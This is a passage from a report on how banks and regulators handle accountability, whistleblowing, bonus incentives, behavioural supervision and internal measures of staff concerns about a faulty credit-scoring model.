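Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Firms must name accountable executives and register them with the regulators. They must also hold back at least 40% of these executives' variable pay for at least four years, unless the sums are small, and reduce it if an executive breaches their duties under the regime. Regulators can disqualify individuals but cannot seek civil fines from them for breaching the duties themselves, so executives mainly risk their bonuses and careers.

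Singapore relies on guidelines, which have applied since September 2021. The regulator, MAS, expects firms to identify the senior managers responsible for core functions, give them suitable authority and hold them to account. Breaking the guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider breaches when it assesses a firm. No good comparison of the three regimes exists, and one would be hard to make because banks in the three countries also differ in many other ways.

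### Protecting and paying people who report

Under the US Dodd-Frank Act, someone whose information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10–30% of the money collected. In its 2024 financial year, the SEC awarded $255 million to 47 people and received nearly 25,000 tips. That is roughly one award for every 500 tips, although awards come several years after the tips.

The best evidence on whether rewards encourage employees to report wrongdoing comes from outside banking. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, they brought 41% of the frauds to light, compared with 14% in industries where such claims were not available. Health care may differ in other ways, for instance because false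 invoices leave a clear trail. But money might matter partly because reporting can damage an employee's career. In 82% of the cases where an employee's name became public, the employee said they had lost their job, left under pressure or received a worse role.

A loan reviewer would get no reward from the SEC for reporting the 30-point deduction, because it harms applicants rather than investors. Another part of Dodd-Frank protects staff at consumer lenders from retaliation if they report violations of consumer finance law, even if only to their employer, but it offers no reward. The CFPB no longer reads the lending statute as covering unintended effects, so a reviewer would also struggle to say which federal law the deduction breaks. The protection covers staff who reasonably but wrongly believe there is a violation, but it is now harder to argue that such a belief is reasonable.

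British rules protect whistleblowers but do not pay them. The FCA and the PRA decided against rewards in 2014 because they saw no evidence that payment brought in more or better reports. Since 2016 larger banks and insurers have had to appoint a senior "whistleblowers' champion" and tell staff that they can go straight to the regulators. An employee who suffers retaliation can claim compensation at an employment tribunal, often after losing the job.

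The protection was tested early at Barclays, where in 2016 the chief executive, Jes Staley, tried to find out who had written anonymous letters criticising a senior colleague he had recruited. In 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined him £642,430, presumably the single fine in the count above, but he kept his job. Staff at other banks could conclude either that regulators will punish a chief executive for trying to identify a whistleblower or that a chief executive can do so and stay in the job.

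The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has the most specific rules on how firms handle reports. A firm must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If an employer treats someone badly after a report, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. The directive covers data protection and consumer protection but not the EU's discrimination directives, although member states can go further. A German reviewer might therefore be better protected when reporting that colleagues approve refusals without reading them, which is a data protection matter, than when reporting that the model disadvantages immigrants. The AI Act extends the protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but its oversight duties for credit scoring don't apply until December 2027, so reviewers have little to report under it yet.

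All these laws mainly help people after a conflict has begun. A reviewer wondering whether to send a two-line email does not think of himself as a whistleblower, and a firm that treats his email as a formal disclosure may frighten him off.

### Bonuses that work against a warning

Suppose the model's owner in the earlier example also has a €20,000 bonus that depends on the September launch. In August a reviewer warns him about the deduction, which would take six weeks to investigate. If he ignores the warning, there is perhaps a 5% chance that somebody later traces the fault to him and the bank takes back €50,000.

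- Cost to him of investigating: €20,000.
- Expected cost to him of ignoring the warning: 5% × €50,000 = €2,500.

The bank would have to raise the penalty to €400,000, or the chance of discovery to 40%, for the expected penalty to equal the €20,000 at stake. It is much cheaper to remove that incentive by moving the bonus date whenever a validator agrees that a concern needs investigation. Requiring the validator's agreement stops the owner from using trivial concerns to excuse an ordinary delay.

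Volume targets work in a similar way. Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a large American bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from fixed salaries to pay based on lending volume. Those officers approved more applications and lent larger sums, and defaults rose by about a quarter. They seem to have given less weight to unfavourable things they knew about applicants, because mentioning these would have lost the sale.

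That bonus pushed officers towards approval, but it would not help applicants whom a model refuses automatically. A manager with a target for cost per application has a reason not to have staff review those refusals, since every file that a person reads raises that cost.

Firms often defer bonuses so that they can take them back if problems emerge. In the earlier example of a bank with too few validators, a fault lasted 1.8 years on average before the next test. Australia's four-year deferral would cover most such faults. So would British rules, which since late 2025 have let banks pay out senior managers' bonuses after four years instead of as many as eight. However, deferral can also weaken the incentive to take care. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) had Indian loan officers assess real past applications under different pay schemes. Officers who gained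 from good loans and lost from bad ones examined files more carefully and made more profitable decisions, but the effect weakened when the payment came later.

A bank could also pay for fairness directly, for example by rewarding a manager for a higher adverse impact ratio. This is risky because the manager can raise the ratio by discouraging weak applicants in one group from applying, or by approving people who can't afford the loan. The reward could also push the manager to treat applicants differently by group, which is unlawful in many places.

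### Are bankers dishonest?

One explanation for bad behaviour in banks is that the work encourages dishonesty or attracts dishonest people. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested this in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*. They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results online. Each winning toss could earn them $20. Because the tosses were private, the researchers couldn't identify individual liars, but they could compare the group's results with the 50% expected by chance.

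Before the tosses, half of the employees answered questions about their job and the other half about everyday matters such as watching television. The second group reported winning 51.6% of tosses, close to chance, while the group asked about their job reported winning 58.2%. If they lied only in their own favour, the group asked about their job misreported about 16% of their losing tosses as wins (8.2 of every 50). Reminding people in other industries of their jobs had no such effect. The researchers concluded that the bank's employees were honest on average, but that the culture of the business undermined their honesty.

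Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran a similar test on a larger sample from several countries. Overall, reminding the bankers of their job did not make them significantly more dishonest. Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks with a worse culture may refuse to take part. That is a fair objection, though the bank in the first study had also agreed to take part.

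The first result also rested on only about 60 people in each half. With ten tosses each, chance typically moves the gap between the halves by nearly three percentage points. The measured gap of 6.6 points was probably real at that bank, but its size is uncertain. Neither study looked at whether people report a fault, which takes effort and some courage as well as honesty. One bank's culture is a poor guide to another's, so a supervisor has to look at each bank.

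### Supervisors who study behaviour

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), began examining behaviour and culture after the financial crisis and hired organisational psychologists to help. Its 2015 book *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* describes how examiners choose a topic, such as how a board makes important decisions. They read minutes, send questionnaires, interview people separately and sit in on meetings. They look first at behaviour, such as who speaks and how the chair responds to disagreement, then at relations within the group, and finally at shared beliefs that might explain both.

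Interviews can reveal what minutes and risk reports leave out. If four members of a risk committee privately tell an examiner that they doubted a model, but the minutes record unanimous approval without discussion, DNB can discuss the discrepancy with the board, which may not have known about it.

The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, published a draft guide on governance and risk culture in July 2024. The guide divides risk culture into leadership from the top, open communication and challenge, incentives, and accountability for risk. These headings help examiners ask similar questions at different banks, but they do not make the answers comparable, since "open challenge" may mean a single sceptical question at one bank and a blocked launch at another.

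Reviews of this kind have clear limits. People behave better when a supervisor is in the room, directors can quickly learn the vocabulary, and banks find it difficult to contest examiners' judgements. Examiners also mostly see the top of the firm. In the earlier example, the risk committee heard only that retail scoring models had no high-rated issues. An examiner in that meeting might notice that nobody asked a question, but would not learn about the twelve files. To find them, she would have to start with a reviewer and follow one concern upwards.

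DNB has described cases in which boards changed after a review, but no study seems to compare reviewed banks with similar unreviewed ones. Supervisors usually review banks that worry them, and some of these would have improved anyway.

### Measures of how a firm handles concerns

A firm can measure what happens to concerns about its models without waiting for a supervisor. Five measures cover most of the process, though each can be misleading.

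| Measure | How it can mislead | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised, per 100 reviewers | A fall can mean better models or more silence | How many planted faults staff notice but don't report |
| Time to decision | Leaves out concerns that are still open | Age of the oldest open concerns |
| Share that led to a change | Rises if the firm records fewer weak concerns | Number of model changes, separate from corrected cases |
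| Reasons for closing | The person who closes a concern chooses the reason | A sample that internal audit compares with the original notes |
| Treatment of the person who raised it | Few people, and many explanations | What they say a year later, and whether they would do it again |

Stubben and Welch (2020) studied records from a large supplier of reporting hotlines. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, they found that American companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements, although managers tend to read a high number of concerns as a bad sign. A company that welcomes reports may also be better run in other respects, so the reports need not be the cause. A few people can also distort the counts. Two people submitted more than half of the SEC's tips in 2024.

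Time to decision is the easiest measure to understate by accident. If a bank closes eight minor concerns in 10 days each and leaves two serious ones open for 400 days, its average for closed concerns is 10 days, but counting the open ones at their current age raises the average to 88 days. The EU's three-month limit for feedback has a similar weakness, because a firm can meet it by writing that it is still looking into the matter.

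The share of staff concerns that lead to a change can rise even as the bank fixes fewer faults. Suppose staff raise 100 concerns in a year and 20 lead to a change. The bank then starts asking for evidence on a form, and 60 concerns go unraised, including eight that would have led to a change. The share rises from 20% to 30% (12 of 40), but eight faults stay in the models.

"Duplicate" deserves the most suspicion of the reasons for closing a concern. If five reviewers report the deduction separately, an administrator may close four of the reports and keep one, although five independent reports are much stronger evidence than one. The register should record the number of reports for each concern.

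Other reviewers care most about how the bank treats the person who raised a concern, but this is where the statistics are weakest. If 12 people raised concerns last year at a bank where 10% of staff leave each year, chance alone would produce three or more departures about one time in nine, so three departures may not be a sign of retaliation. Some people also speak up because they have already decided to leave. The bank has to look at each case, including pay, ratings and moves to another team, and the person who does this should not report to the manager concerned. The bank can't do the same for anonymous reports because it doesn't know who made them.

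All five measures become less reliable if managers' bonuses depend on them. A target for concerns raised will lead staff to report trivial ones, and a target for speed will lead them to close difficult ones early. Internal audit can get more reliable evidence by sending a concern through the system. It could ask a reviewer to report a real but harmless fault that a validator has already confirmed, such as a wrong screen label that does not affect decisions. It could then record who received the report, how the wording changed and when someone replied.
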